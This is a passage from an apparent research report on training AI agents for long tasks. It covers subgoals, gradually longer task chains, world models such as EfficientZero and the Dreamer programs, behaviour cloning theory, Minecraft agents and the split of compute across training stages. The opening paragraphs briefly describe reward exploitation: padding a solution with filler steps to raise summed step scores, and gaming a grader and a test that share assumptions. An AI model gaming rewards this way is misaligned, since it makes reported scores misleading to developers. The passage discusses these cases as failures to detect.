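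The way step scores are combined can also make the reward exploitable. Zhang describes a method, PURE, that judges a solution by its worst remaining step instead of the sum of its step scores. Suppose one solution has four sound steps that each score 0.9, while another has ten harmless filler steps that each score 0.9 and one serious error that scores 0.1. Adding the scores gives 3.6 for the sound solution and 9.1 for the flawed one. Taking the lowest score gives 0.9 and 0.1, which ranks the sound solution higher.

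Developers can catch this kind of exploitation when they can compare a grader's scores with real results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, warns that the signals used to train and test agents may rest on the same assumptions about progress. If the grader and the test both overvalue detailed business plans, an agent could score higher on both without getting better at running a business.

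Checking a grader against real outcomes takes far fewer long attempts than training on those outcomes directly. A few hundred completed projects would be enough to show whether plans the grader rates highly succeed 10 percentage points more often than the rest. But each project still takes just as long, and a learner trained against the grader will start to produce plans unlike the ones in the check. Developers would then need new outcomes to check whether the grader was still accurate.

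## Splitting long tasks into subgoals and building up from short ones

Step scores add feedback within a long task. Trainers can also divide the task into short parts, each with its own result, or start with short tasks and gradually make them longer.

### Treating a skill as one decision

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the standard description of such parts, which they call options. An option is a skill with three components:

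- A start condition lists the situations in which the learner may use the skill.
- A policy chooses the actions while the skill is running.
- A stopping rule gives the probability that the skill ends in each situation.

Opening a door is one example of a skill, or option. The learner can start this option only when there is a door, the policy reaches for the knob and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open. The start condition reduces what the learner has to learn, because the policy only has to work near doors. An ordinary action is an option that always lasts one step, so a learner can mix actions and longer skills. The Sudoku agents that filled several cells at once used a simple version of this idea.

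Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, with two possible actions at each step. A learner that chooses among four skills, each lasting 50 steps, makes 20 decisions instead of 1,000.

| | Without skills | Choosing among skills | Learning one skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per attempt | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Possible sequences of decisions | about 10³⁰¹ | about 1 trillion | about 10¹⁵ |
| Steps of experience per attempt | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

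When choosing among skills, the learner adds up the rewards from each block of 50 steps, then adds its estimate of the reward still to come after the block. Information about the final reward passes back through 20 estimates instead of 1,000. If noise grows in proportion to the number of decisions, the learner may also need up to 50 times fewer episodes for each update. When learning a skill, it gets feedback within 50 steps on whether it reached the subgoal, and each full attempt at the task provides 20 practice runs.

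The time until the final result stays the same. If the 1,000 steps take a year, the learner still waits a year to find out whether it chose the right skills, although it may need fewer year-long attempts.

A learner that uses skills can also be slow to react, since it changes course only every 50 steps. Sutton and colleagues showed that it can do better by interrupting a skill when it estimates that switching to another would be more valuable.

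### When splitting saves data

Learning the skills takes data, so the saving is largest when the learner can use each skill many times. *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that collects rubbish in a building where many floors have the same layout. Once the robot has learned one floor, it knows all the others with that layout.

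They prove an upper limit on the reward a learner loses while it is still learning. The usual limit is proportional to S, the number of situations in the whole task. Theirs replaces S with

M × √K

where M is the number of situations in the largest part and K is the number of different kinds of part. Suppose the building has 100 floors of about 50 positions each, in four types. S is then 5,000 and M√K is 100, so the limit is 50 times lower. The average loss per episode shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so the robot would reach a given guarantee in about 2,500 times fewer episodes. Even if every floor were different, M√K would be only 500, because the robot knows that no single move can take it far beyond its current floor.

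The length of an episode affects both limits in the same way, so the saving comes from small, repeated parts. It would be much larger for a project of hundreds of similar bug fixes than for one in which every stage is new. The proof also assumes that the learner knows in advance where to split the task and which parts are identical. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference (2020) objected that learners generally don't have this information in practice.

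*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang et al., 2019) found that much of the benefit of hierarchy in its experiments came from exploration. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor or push blocks around. Programs that set a new subgoal every ten steps did well, while ordinary programs made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

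To find out why, the researchers trained an ordinary program partly on its own experience and partly on experience collected by a program with subgoals. When the ordinary program also added up rewards over three steps, it did about as well as the program with subgoals on three of the four tasks, and slightly worse in the corridor. Once it had useful experience, it didn't need subgoals to learn which actions were good.

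A follow-up experiment used no subgoals. Five ordinary programs took turns controlling the robot, with one picked at random every few steps. This matched the programs with subgoals on all but one task, probably because following one program for several steps takes the robot further than changing direction at random every step.

Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusion to these tasks and the kinds of hierarchy they tested. They also cite earlier navigation experiments in which subgoals reduced the experience needed by a factor of three to five.

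### Skills inside sequence models

A pretrained model can gain a great deal from subgoals, although a model pretrained on human behaviour already explores better than a robot that moves at random and so might gain less. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) found one such case in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained small models to predict the next action of expert programs that visited coloured locations in a set order. Some experts moved through a grid, and others controlled a simulated four-legged robot.

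The researchers could identify an expert's current subgoal from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, even though the training data contained no rewards or subgoal labels. They froze the model and trained a second network to steer it by changing those activations. This network learned to keep each setting for many steps and to switch when the expert moved on to another location. Each setting produced a skill, such as "go to blue", that ended when the network switched settings.

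The researchers then used reinforcement learning to choose the settings. The new tasks had longer sequences of locations in unfamiliar orders, with a reward only after the whole sequence was correct. When the pretrained model chose individual actions, it succeeded about once in a million attempts, so GRPO had almost nothing to learn from and failed within a million episodes. Reinforcement learning on the settings reached a high success rate.

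A version that had to choose a new setting at every step also began with a relatively high success rate, but it did not learn to solve the tasks. Better exploration was therefore not enough here, and making fewer decisions probably also helped with credit assignment. This differs from the result for Nachum's robots, perhaps because the new tasks gave no reward for partial success.

Kobayashi and colleagues built every task out of subgoals that appeared in the training data, which made the skills easier to find and reuse. They advise caution because the set-up was so controlled, and they leave larger models and tasks to future work.

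### Chaining short problems

Trainers who have plenty of short tasks but few long ones can join the short ones together. *h1* did this with school mathematics problems. In one example, a babysitter's pay sets the price of a wallet in the next problem, whose answer sets the length of a letter in a third. The model gets a reward only if the last answer is right.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. The table compares this with other ways of using the same amount of training compute.

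| Problems in the chain | Before training | Single problems only | Chains of five only | Random mix of lengths | Gradually longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 82.7% | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 43.4% | 12.7% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 20.4% | 2.0% | 36.4% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

A model that solved 82.8% of single problems solved only 20% of chains of three, compared with the 57% expected if errors were independent. Keeping track of earlier results therefore seems to be a separate skill, and training on single problems barely improved it. Training on gradually longer chains roughly tripled the success rate on chains of five, but the model still failed nine in ten of them.

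The training also helped with harder problems that were not chained together. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, while ordinary training on single problems raised it to 6.9%.

In the accompanying proof, gradual lengthening avoids the exponential growth in attempts that comes from starting with the full chain. Suppose the trainers add a step only when the learner has mastered the one before. To complete a 20-step chain half the time, the learner has to get each step right about 96.6% of the time. By the time it practises step 20, it gets through the first 19 in about half of its attempts, so it often gets useful feedback on the new step. Mistakes at that step become rare as it improves, but about 30 attempts are still enough to include one. The number of attempts needed per update therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the chain. In the same model,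 rewarding every correct step gives the same growth, so gradual lengthening can replace step-by-step grading.

The proof assumes that the learner doesn't forget earlier steps and that trainers can score every shorter version of the task. Trainers can score the first three problems in a chain because those have a correct answer, but the first three months of a business may not produce a result that anyone can score.

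Long examples can also be scarce. When the researchers replaced some of the long chains with shorter ones, the model reached nearly the same accuracy, but only after more training. Forecasters should therefore expect the savings in long data to be partly offset by extra training compute.

*R-HORIZON* (2025) reports a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on pairs of linked problems raised the model's accuracy on pairs of competition problems from 16.4% to 34.1%, while training on single problems raised it only to 16.7%. Training on chains of four raised accuracy on chains of eight easier problems from 11.8% to 50.6%. This is good evidence that practice on short chains helps with chains twice as long, at least when the parts are familiar and the links between them are simple.

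### Raising the time limit

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to reproducing the results of research papers, which can take an agent more than 12 hours per attempt. They trained an existing 106-billion-parameter model to copy thousands of attempts by Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These attempts were too long for the model to read at once, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces and put the task description and the paper at the start of each.

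They then used reinforcement learning with time limits of two, four and finally six hours. When time ran out, another model scored the code against a detailed list of requirements. The agent could therefore earn partial credit after two hours without finishing the job.

| Stage of training | Score |
|---|---|
| General training only | 38.6 |
| Copying split attempts | 55.9 |
| Two-hour limit | 57.3 |
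| Four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Six-hour limit | 62.6 |

Copying accounted for almost three-quarters of the gain. It also lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns to 733, so the model had learned to work for much longer before any reinforcement learning on these tasks. The score rose at every later stage, but each stage also added training, so these figures don't show how much raising the limit gradually helped.

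Reinforcement learning brought smaller gains on other kinds of work. The agent fixed 62.8% of a set of software bugs, up from 60.8%, and completed 8 of 48 difficult command-line tasks, up from 7.

### What short segments can leave out

A learner with a time limit gets no information about what happens after it. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) prove that losing information in this way can make a task impossible to learn, even with unlimited data and a perfect learning algorithm. They study learners that cannot try actions themselves and have only fixed-length segments of H steps, cut from recorded episodes.

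In the simplest example, the learner chooses left or right at the start. Both choices lead into the same corridor, where it makes no decisions and gets no rewards. The corridor lasts more than H steps, and at the end the learner gets a reward of 1 if it chose left and 0 if it chose right.

Suppose the training segments all begin after the first choice and end before the reward. Every segment then looks the same whichever way the episode began. Collecting more segments adds no information about the choice, so no algorithm that uses only these segments can reliably choose left.

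Adding the missing segments would not be enough, because some would show the choice and others the reward, with nothing to connect the two. The learner needs either whole episodes or a description of each situation that records the first choice. With that record, bootstrapping could pass the reward back from each segment to the one before it. The example is therefore a strong objection to training on isolated segments, but a weaker one to methods that link segments through a value function.

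A short segment can also favour the wrong action, much as a short discount horizon can. In another of their examples, a greedy action earns 1 point each time it is taken, but taking it even once brings a large penalty at the end. With 11 steps and a penalty of 100, a learner that always takes the greedy action ends with −89, while one that never takes it ends with 0. A learner that receives only the rewards before the penalty will favour the greedy action.

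Shorter horizons have helped in practice, as with SHARSA on robot tasks. Nidadala and Guthi don't dispute this, but they argue that such successes depend on the segments containing enough information to identify the best policy, which researchers rarely check. The h1 model meets this condition because its reward always depends on the final answer of a complete chain. An agent that stops after six hours may not meet it if a poor design causes trouble only in the tenth hour.

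### How many projects split cleanly

In 2026, forecasters discussed why AI systems could complete some software projects that would take a person months or years. One explanation is that these projects are unusually easy to divide. A developer recreating an existing program that comes with tests can pick one failing test, look up how the original behaves, fix that problem and run all the tests again, and needs to understand only a small part of the project to do so.

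One way to measure how much continuous work a project requires from any one person is to imagine a large team in which every worker is replaced by a newcomer after a week. If the team could still finish at a reasonable cost, the project requires at most a week of continuous work from anyone, however many years of labour it takes in total. By this measure, some of the largest projects that AI systems have completed may be only a few days long.

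AI systems may do better than the comparison with people suggests, because they can read a project's notes and code much faster than a newcomer can. If they are especially good at handovers, they could do well on projects that would be very inefficient for a team of temporary workers. Even a system limited to week-long pieces of work might speed up AI research considerably. Cotra's 2022 forecast depends on this kind of automation.

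Other projects are harder to divide. Programs that run many processes at once, or that depend on a new algorithm, are hard to build one small fix at a time. A series of newcomers might also pass every test but leave code that is hard to maintain. AI research is hard to divide where it depends on choosing the right expensive experiments.

Somebody also has to decide how to divide the project. If a team splits a large program in the wrong places, every part may pass its own tests, and the team may discover only months later that the parts don't work together.

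## Learned world models

Subgoals and gradually longer tasks reduce how much a learner has to practise at once, but the learner still practises in the real environment. A world model is a network that predicts the next observation and reward from the current situation and a proposed action. The learner can practise or plan using these predictions instead.

The world model gets feedback at every step, because the next observation shows whether its last prediction was right. That feedback also contains much more information than a reward. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu et al., 2021) points out that a reward is a single number, while a network's description of the next situation contains at least a few hundred.

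World models can reduce the number of real interactions a learner needs, which helps when these are slow, dangerous or scarce. They can also save money if a prediction costs less than running the real environment. But simulated practice uses computation too, so a learner may need far less real experience and still use as many FLOP as before.

### Errors that build up

A long series of predictions, or rollout, is less reliable than a single one. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step rollout is entirely right only 37% of the time.

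| Steps in the rollout | 99% accuracy per step | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 85% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 24,000 | practically 0% | practically 0% | 9% |

This is only a rough guide. Some errors, such as a misplaced cloud, are harmless, while others make every later prediction worse.

The usual remedy is to keep rollouts short and use a value function to estimate later rewards. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, a program that works this way. It starts from a recorded situation, predicts about 16 steps ahead, and adds the value function's estimate of all later rewards to the rewards it predicted. The next rollout starts from another recorded situation, so prediction errors build up over only about 16 steps. Information about distant rewards still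 has to pass back through many of the value function's estimates, with the problems that such long chains bring.

### MuZero and EfficientZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero chooses moves by searching through possible continuations using the rules of the game. Its successor, MuZero, searches with a learned model instead of the rules. Before each move, it predicts where different sequences of actions would lead and uses a value function to evaluate the resulting positions. It then trains its policy to imitate the choices the search favoured.

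MuZero played Atari games at a superhuman level, but only after a lot of practice. Ye and colleagues tested MuZero and their own version of it, EfficientZero, on 26 games with two hours of play each. In the table, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is a human player's score. SPR, the best earlier method on this test, does not plan with a world model.

| Program | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
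|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | about 925 hours | 220% | 96% |
| SPR | 2 hours | 70% | 42% |
| MuZero | 2 hours | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 194% | 109% |

EfficientZero roughly matched DQN with about 500 times less play. A world model was not enough by itself, since MuZero did worse than SPR. MuZero trains its model only to predict rewards, values and its own choices of action. EfficientZero also trains its model to match the situation that comes next. Without this extra training, EfficientZero's median score fell from 109% to 34%.

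Its other two changes mattered less. One predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, a player who stands still will clearly miss the ball, but the exact frame in which the point is lost is hard to predict. Removing this change lowered the median to 55%. The other change uses the model to correct value estimates that are based on old play, and removing it lowered the median to 84%.

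EfficientZero's results were less even than its mean score suggests. It beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games, and Breakout alone accounts for over a quarter of the mean. In Private Eye, where points are rare, it scored 97 against a human score of 69,571. Predicting the next situation helps a learner understand what it has seen, but doesn't necessarily help it find rewards it has never found before.

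### Diamonds in Minecraft

Collecting a diamond in the video game Minecraft takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. They have to gather materials and make a series of tools in a world that is different each time. DreamerV3 was the first program to do this without human data or a hand-designed series of easier tasks. In each of ten training runs, it found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Each run took nine days on one graphics processor (GPU). *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, reports that the program collected diamonds in 0.4% of episodes by the end of training.

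In Minecraft, DreamerV3 earned 1 point for each of the 12 items leading up to and including a diamond, so it did not have to learn the whole task from a single final reward. Its discount horizon was 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of play, so a reward one minute away counted for only about 3% of its value. The result shows that an agent can learn a long task from short imagined rollouts when it gets rewards for intermediate steps. The researchers also simplified the controls for making items and breaking blocks.

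DreamerV3 needed less experience partly because it used more computation on each step. It trained on each recorded step 32 times, whereas OpenAI Five learned more slowly when it reused data even two or three times. If every reused step started a new rollout, DreamerV3 processed about 500 imagined steps for each real one. Hafner and colleagues report that PPO got through the same amount of experience about ten times faster than DreamerV3, unless the speed of the environment limited it.

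On a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, DreamerV3 did better after 100 million steps than two older programs did after a billion. If the older programs needed only a tenth as much computation per step, total computation would be about the same. In that case, a forecaster who reduced training FLOP by the full data saving would underestimate the computation needed.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a program, Dreamer 4, to play Minecraft without any practice in the real game. It learned a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It then learned to copy useful actions from the recordings and improved on them through reinforcement learning inside the model. In testing, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 one-hour episodes and got a diamond in 0.7%.

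The table compares it with DreamerV3 and with VPT, an OpenAI program that learned mostly from online videos.

| Program | Recorded human play | Its own play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, copying only | 272,500 hours | none | sticks in 53% of episodes |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 272,500 hours | 194,000 hours | diamonds |
| DreamerV3 | none | 1,400 hours | diamonds in 0.4% of episodes |
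| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours | none | diamonds in 0.7% of episodes |

DreamerV3 had simpler controls and shorter episodes, so its success rate isn't directly comparable with Dreamer 4's. During the test, Dreamer 4 also received a fixed series of prompts specifying which item to pursue next, so it did not have to work out the order of the subgoals itself.

Its world model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds. A person tried 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, but items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason. The model is therefore good enough for practising short skills, but not a 20-minute plan from start to finish.

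Simulating Minecraft this way probably took at least as much computing power as running the game. The world model produces 21 frames a second on one high-end GPU, about the speed of the game, and the researchers trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips. But the program needed no practice in the real game, an advantage that would matter more for a robot that could break things while learning.

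### Cotra's objection to EfficientZero

Cotra did not count EfficientZero as evidence of human-level data efficiency, because it needed two hours to learn what she thought a person would grasp within a minute. By that estimate, the program was at least 120 times slower to learn.

Her comparison is about understanding a game rather than playing it well. The human players in the benchmark also had about two hours to practise, so comparing EfficientZero's scores with theirs is fair in terms of playing time.

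Cotra proposed testing whether a program trained on many games could then learn a new one within a few hours. The later Dreamer programs do not pass this test. DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks but learned each from scratch. Hafner and colleagues still list EfficientZero as the best performer on the two-hour Atari benchmark. Dreamer 4 needed thousands of hours of recordings of one game.

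One Dreamer 4 experiment comes closer. Hafner and colleagues trained a world model on videos of all three of Minecraft's worlds, but included the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only one. In the other two, the model's prediction accuracy still improved at least three-quarters as much as it would have with all the actions. The model could therefore apply what it had learned about the controls to worlds where it had not been given the actions. However, it had already been trained on videos of those worlds, and the experiment measured how well it predicted, not how well it played. Cotra's objection still holds against these programs, though it matters less to her 2022 forecast, which does not require the first transformative systems to learn efficiently.

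### World models for language-model agents

Language models can act as world models for tasks that consist of text. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) used this to train agents that enter machine learning competitions. Running an agent's code normally means training a new model on a GPU, and these runs took up most of the training cost. The researchers instead asked a copy of the agent's original language model to read the code and predict its score. The model predicts the result of a whole program run at once, which avoids a long rollout.

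Averaging removes the random noise in predicted scores but not the bias. The researchers therefore ran the real code for about 10% of the groups of attempts and used the results to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into more realistic ones. They gave the real results more weight when the predictions were less accurate. The scores below are the agents' average percentiles on the leaderboards of competitions they had not trained on.

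| Source of rewards | 4 billion parameters: GPU-hours | Score | 9 billion parameters: GPU-hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real runs only | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
| Predictions with corrections from real runs | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

Training cost fell by a factor of more than three, and the scores rose slightly. Mixing predicted and real scores without the corrections gave 13.5 and 16.8, which is worse than using real runs alone. The fitted curve never reverses the order of two predictions, so it can't fix cases where the model rates a bad solution above a good one.

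Cotra's formula would leave out most of this saving in computation, because it counts only the model's own processing, and the saving came from running fewer of the programs that the agent wrote. A forecast for AI research should include both, since experiments can use far more computation than the thinking behind them. It is less clear that a language model could predict the result of a new idea tested at a much larger scale, as Patel's $10 million trial run would require.

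*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen language model team, presents world models for seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search and phone apps. The team trained them on more than 10 million recorded interactions. Another language model scored their predictions against what really happened, and the larger world model averaged 58.7 out of 100. It did best on software engineering, at 68.5, and worst on web search, at 37.8, because search results depend on facts that keep changing.

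Even an inaccurate simulator was useful for training. An agent that practiced in 4,000 simulated office-style environments, a type the world model had not been trained on, improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. Accuracy still mattered, because using a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator produced almost no gain.

Practice with simulated search also beat practice with a live search engine, by 50.3% to 45.6%. The simulator could withhold part of an answer to make the agent keep looking, or invent a fictional world so that the agent couldn't answer from memory. An agent can learn to search in a world full of false facts if searching works realistically there. The team presents this control over practice, not lower cost, as the reason to use a simulator.

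### Long tasks that a model could cover

Yang and colleagues' method requires results that are expensive to obtain but predictable from the agent's work, and a steady supply of real results to correct the predictions. Some laboratory science meets these conditions. A chemistry laboratory that runs thousands of similar reactions could train a model on them and check its predictions within days. Drug trials fit much less well, because their results may depend on biology that nobody has measured and can take years to arrive. A model trained on past experiments is also least reliable where a discovery would contradict those experiments.

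For office work, companies could build simulated environments from their existing records. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs an environment from logs of past interactions when the original system is unavailable. In nine environments, actions an agent chose in the reconstruction worked in the real system more often than those chosen with a simpler simulator. The method could help train agents to use booking systems or customer databases, which respond in much the same way each time.

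The effects of management decisions are harder to learn from records. If companies tend to cut prices when sales are already falling, a model may learn that price cuts lead to poor sales, and an agent that practises in it will avoid them even when they would help. Records that favour successes can also make a model's predictions too optimistic. For this reason, Dreamer 4's world model learned from an ordinary sample of play, without the extra successful clips used to teach the agent actions. Published business cases may have the same bias towards success. Competitors may also respond to a new strategy in ways that no record contains.

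Corrections from real results would also take a long time. If 10% of the 100 million long tasks in Kokotajlo's estimate still had to be real rather than simulated, and those tasks were software projects, a million copies of a model could finish them in about four months. But there aren't enough companies to test business strategies on that scale.

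## Pretraining on human data in place of long-horizon reinforcement learning

A simulator still needs real outcomes to stay accurate, and a business strategy can take years to produce one. But people have already waited for many such outcomes, and their records show how they acted afterwards. A model trained to imitate those records can pick up some of what people learned without waiting years for new outcomes.

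Researchers call this behaviour cloning. It uses no reward. For each recorded situation s and action a, training adjusts the model to reduce

−log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to the action the person took. Pretraining a language model is behaviour cloning on text: the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

In pretraining on human data, the feedback horizon is a single token or action. For example, an engineer might spend two years finding out that a certain database fails under heavy load, then pick a different one on the first day of the next project. That choice appears in the records as one line of code. A model trained on those records gets feedback on the line within a few tokens, although the engineer needed two years to learn to write it. However, the model may learn when people make this choice without learning why.

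### Whether copying errors build up

The classic worry about behaviour cloning is that small errors compound. A model trained to copy recordings of a careful driver has examples only from the middle of the lane. If it drifts towards the edge, it reaches a situation that the recordings don't cover, and it may make worse mistakes there.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a copy makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps and never recovers. It loses about 5 steps' worth of reward on average in a 100-step task, and about 19 in a 200-step task. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss because the copy has twice as many chances to make a mistake and loses about twice as much each time.

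Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several episodes while gradually replacing the expert's policy with the learner's. In later methods, the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches. Both approaches need an expert during training, so old records aren't enough.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that copying from records alone can avoid the problem. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the loss is at most

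8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the range of the total reward, N is the number of policies the model could represent, n is the number of recorded episodes and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the task does not appear. With R at 1, a million possible policies and δ at 5%, 14,000 recordings guarantee a loss of at most 1%, whether each lasts ten steps or a million.

The proof compares whole episodes. A policy that departs from the expert's in 10% of episodes can lose at most 10% of the reward. It also conflicts with about 10% of the recordings, so its chance of matching 100 of them in a row is about 1 in 38,000. A bad policy is more likely to go wrong somewhere in a longer task, but each recording is also more likely to reveal the fault. The sum of −log π over an episode measures how well the model predicts the whole episode, and language models already train on it.

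The guarantee has three main conditions:

- The total reward stays within a fixed range as the task gets longer.
- The model can represent the expert's policy exactly.
- The same parameters handle every step, so a longer task does not need a more complicated policy.

The table shows how the limit on the loss grows with the number of steps H when the first or third condition fails.

| | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
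|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit | no growth | proportional to H |
| Each step's reward has a fixed limit | proportional to H | proportional to H² |

Human data is harder to copy because people do not always act the same way in the same situation. The loss shrinks only with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving the loss takes four times as many recordings. With a fixed limit on the total reward, the loss still does not grow with H.

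Foster and colleagues tested the theory by copying expert networks in tasks of different lengths. Length made little difference for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game Beam Rider, but it mattered when the model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. Longer series needed a more complex expert, so the third condition no longer held. Many long projects may be closer to the bracket task, since they involve more commitments to keep track of.

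The second condition can fail too. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proves that when a model cannot represent the expert exactly, any method resembling next-token prediction can do worse than the best available model by a factor that grows at least in proportion to H. Robots face a harder problem, because their movements vary continuously. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), their errors can compound exponentially, and changing the learning procedure cannot prevent it.

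These results make the old quadratic bound a poor default for language models, which choose from a fixed list of tokens and use the same parameters at every step. But this theorem, like those on reinforcement learning, is about the number of episodes, so the amount of data to process still grows with the length of the task.

### Minecraft with and without human video

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) compared reinforcement learning with and without pretraining on human data. The agent's task was to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, which takes skilled players more than 20 minutes.

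Online videos show the game but not which keys the player pressed, so the researchers paid people to play while software recorded their keyboard and mouse. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that works out each action from the frames before and after it, and it got 90.6% of keypresses right. The network then labeled about 70,000 hours of clean footage, selected from some 270,000 hours of video. Further tests suggested that 100 hours of paid recordings, costing about $2,000, would have been enough.

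A model trained to predict the labelled actions learned to chop trees, swim and hunt, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning for about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, with a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe.

| Starting point | Final reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | almost none | never reliably collected logs |
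| Copied from all the videos | about 13 | mined iron ore and made furnaces |
| Also copied from videos of the early game | 25 | made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

The best agent made iron pickaxes in over 80% of episodes and collected diamonds in almost 20%. People with the same goal and time limit made iron pickaxes in 57% of attempts and collected diamonds in 15%, but they made diamond pickaxes more often than the agent, in 12% of attempts.

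The random network failed because it almost never found the first reward. Collecting a log requires holding down the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that attacks at random half the time would do this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

The human data remained useful after reinforcement learning began, as it did for AlphaStar. When the researchers removed a penalty for moving away from the policy copied from humans, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes. The agent had probably forgotten skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, before it got far enough to benefit from them.

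This is strong evidence that human data can replace a very large amount of exploration. It is weaker evidence about delayed feedback, because the agent earned a reward for every item in all three cases. Human data is also not the only solution, since DreamerV3 later found diamonds without it, though with simpler controls.

The study also found that a model can learn more in pretraining than its performance shows. The copying model's performance levelled off about a third of the way through pretraining, but versions saved later still did better than earlier ones after further training on recordings of people building houses.

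### How developers divide the compute

Developers of language models follow the same order, but the balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning varies widely.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the computing time used to train Olmo 3, a family of open models. Training the shared base of the 32-billion-parameter version took 1.12 million GPU-hours. The later training that produced its reasoning model, mostly reinforcement learning, took about 97,000 GPU-hours, or 8% of the total.

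That figure excludes experiments. For each hour in a final run, the Olmo team spent about two hours on experiments for pretraining and 10 to 13 for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports the same general pattern at OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax.

Specialized coding models can instead use more compute after pretraining than during it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* states that this was true of Composer 1.5, compared with the pretraining of its base model. For a later model, Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's own training at 85% of the total compute. That may include some further next-token prediction on code, so the share for reinforcement learning could be lower.

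OpenAI also relied heavily on later training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, GPT-4o, so later training accounted for 18 months of improvement. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-5's final run used less total compute than GPT-4.5's.

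Cotra's language-model anchor allowed for reinforcement learning with far less data than pretraining. Reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute and still have far less data, because each score requires a long attempt. The Olmo reasoning model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens of its own attempts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each, so it learned from fewer than two million scored attempts.

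### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, the skills for long tasks have to come from human records. If it can also add new abilities, developers can train skills that those records don't contain, but they may have to train on long episodes to do it.

Researchers often test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning might raise the single-attempt rate to 60% without enabling the model to solve any problem it could never solve before.

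*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the disagreement about what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models match or beat their reinforcement-trained versions when both get enough attempts, which suggests that the training mostly sharpened abilities the base models already had. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning combines existing skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

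Shen and colleagues studied the question under controlled conditions by pretraining models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before moving, and trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

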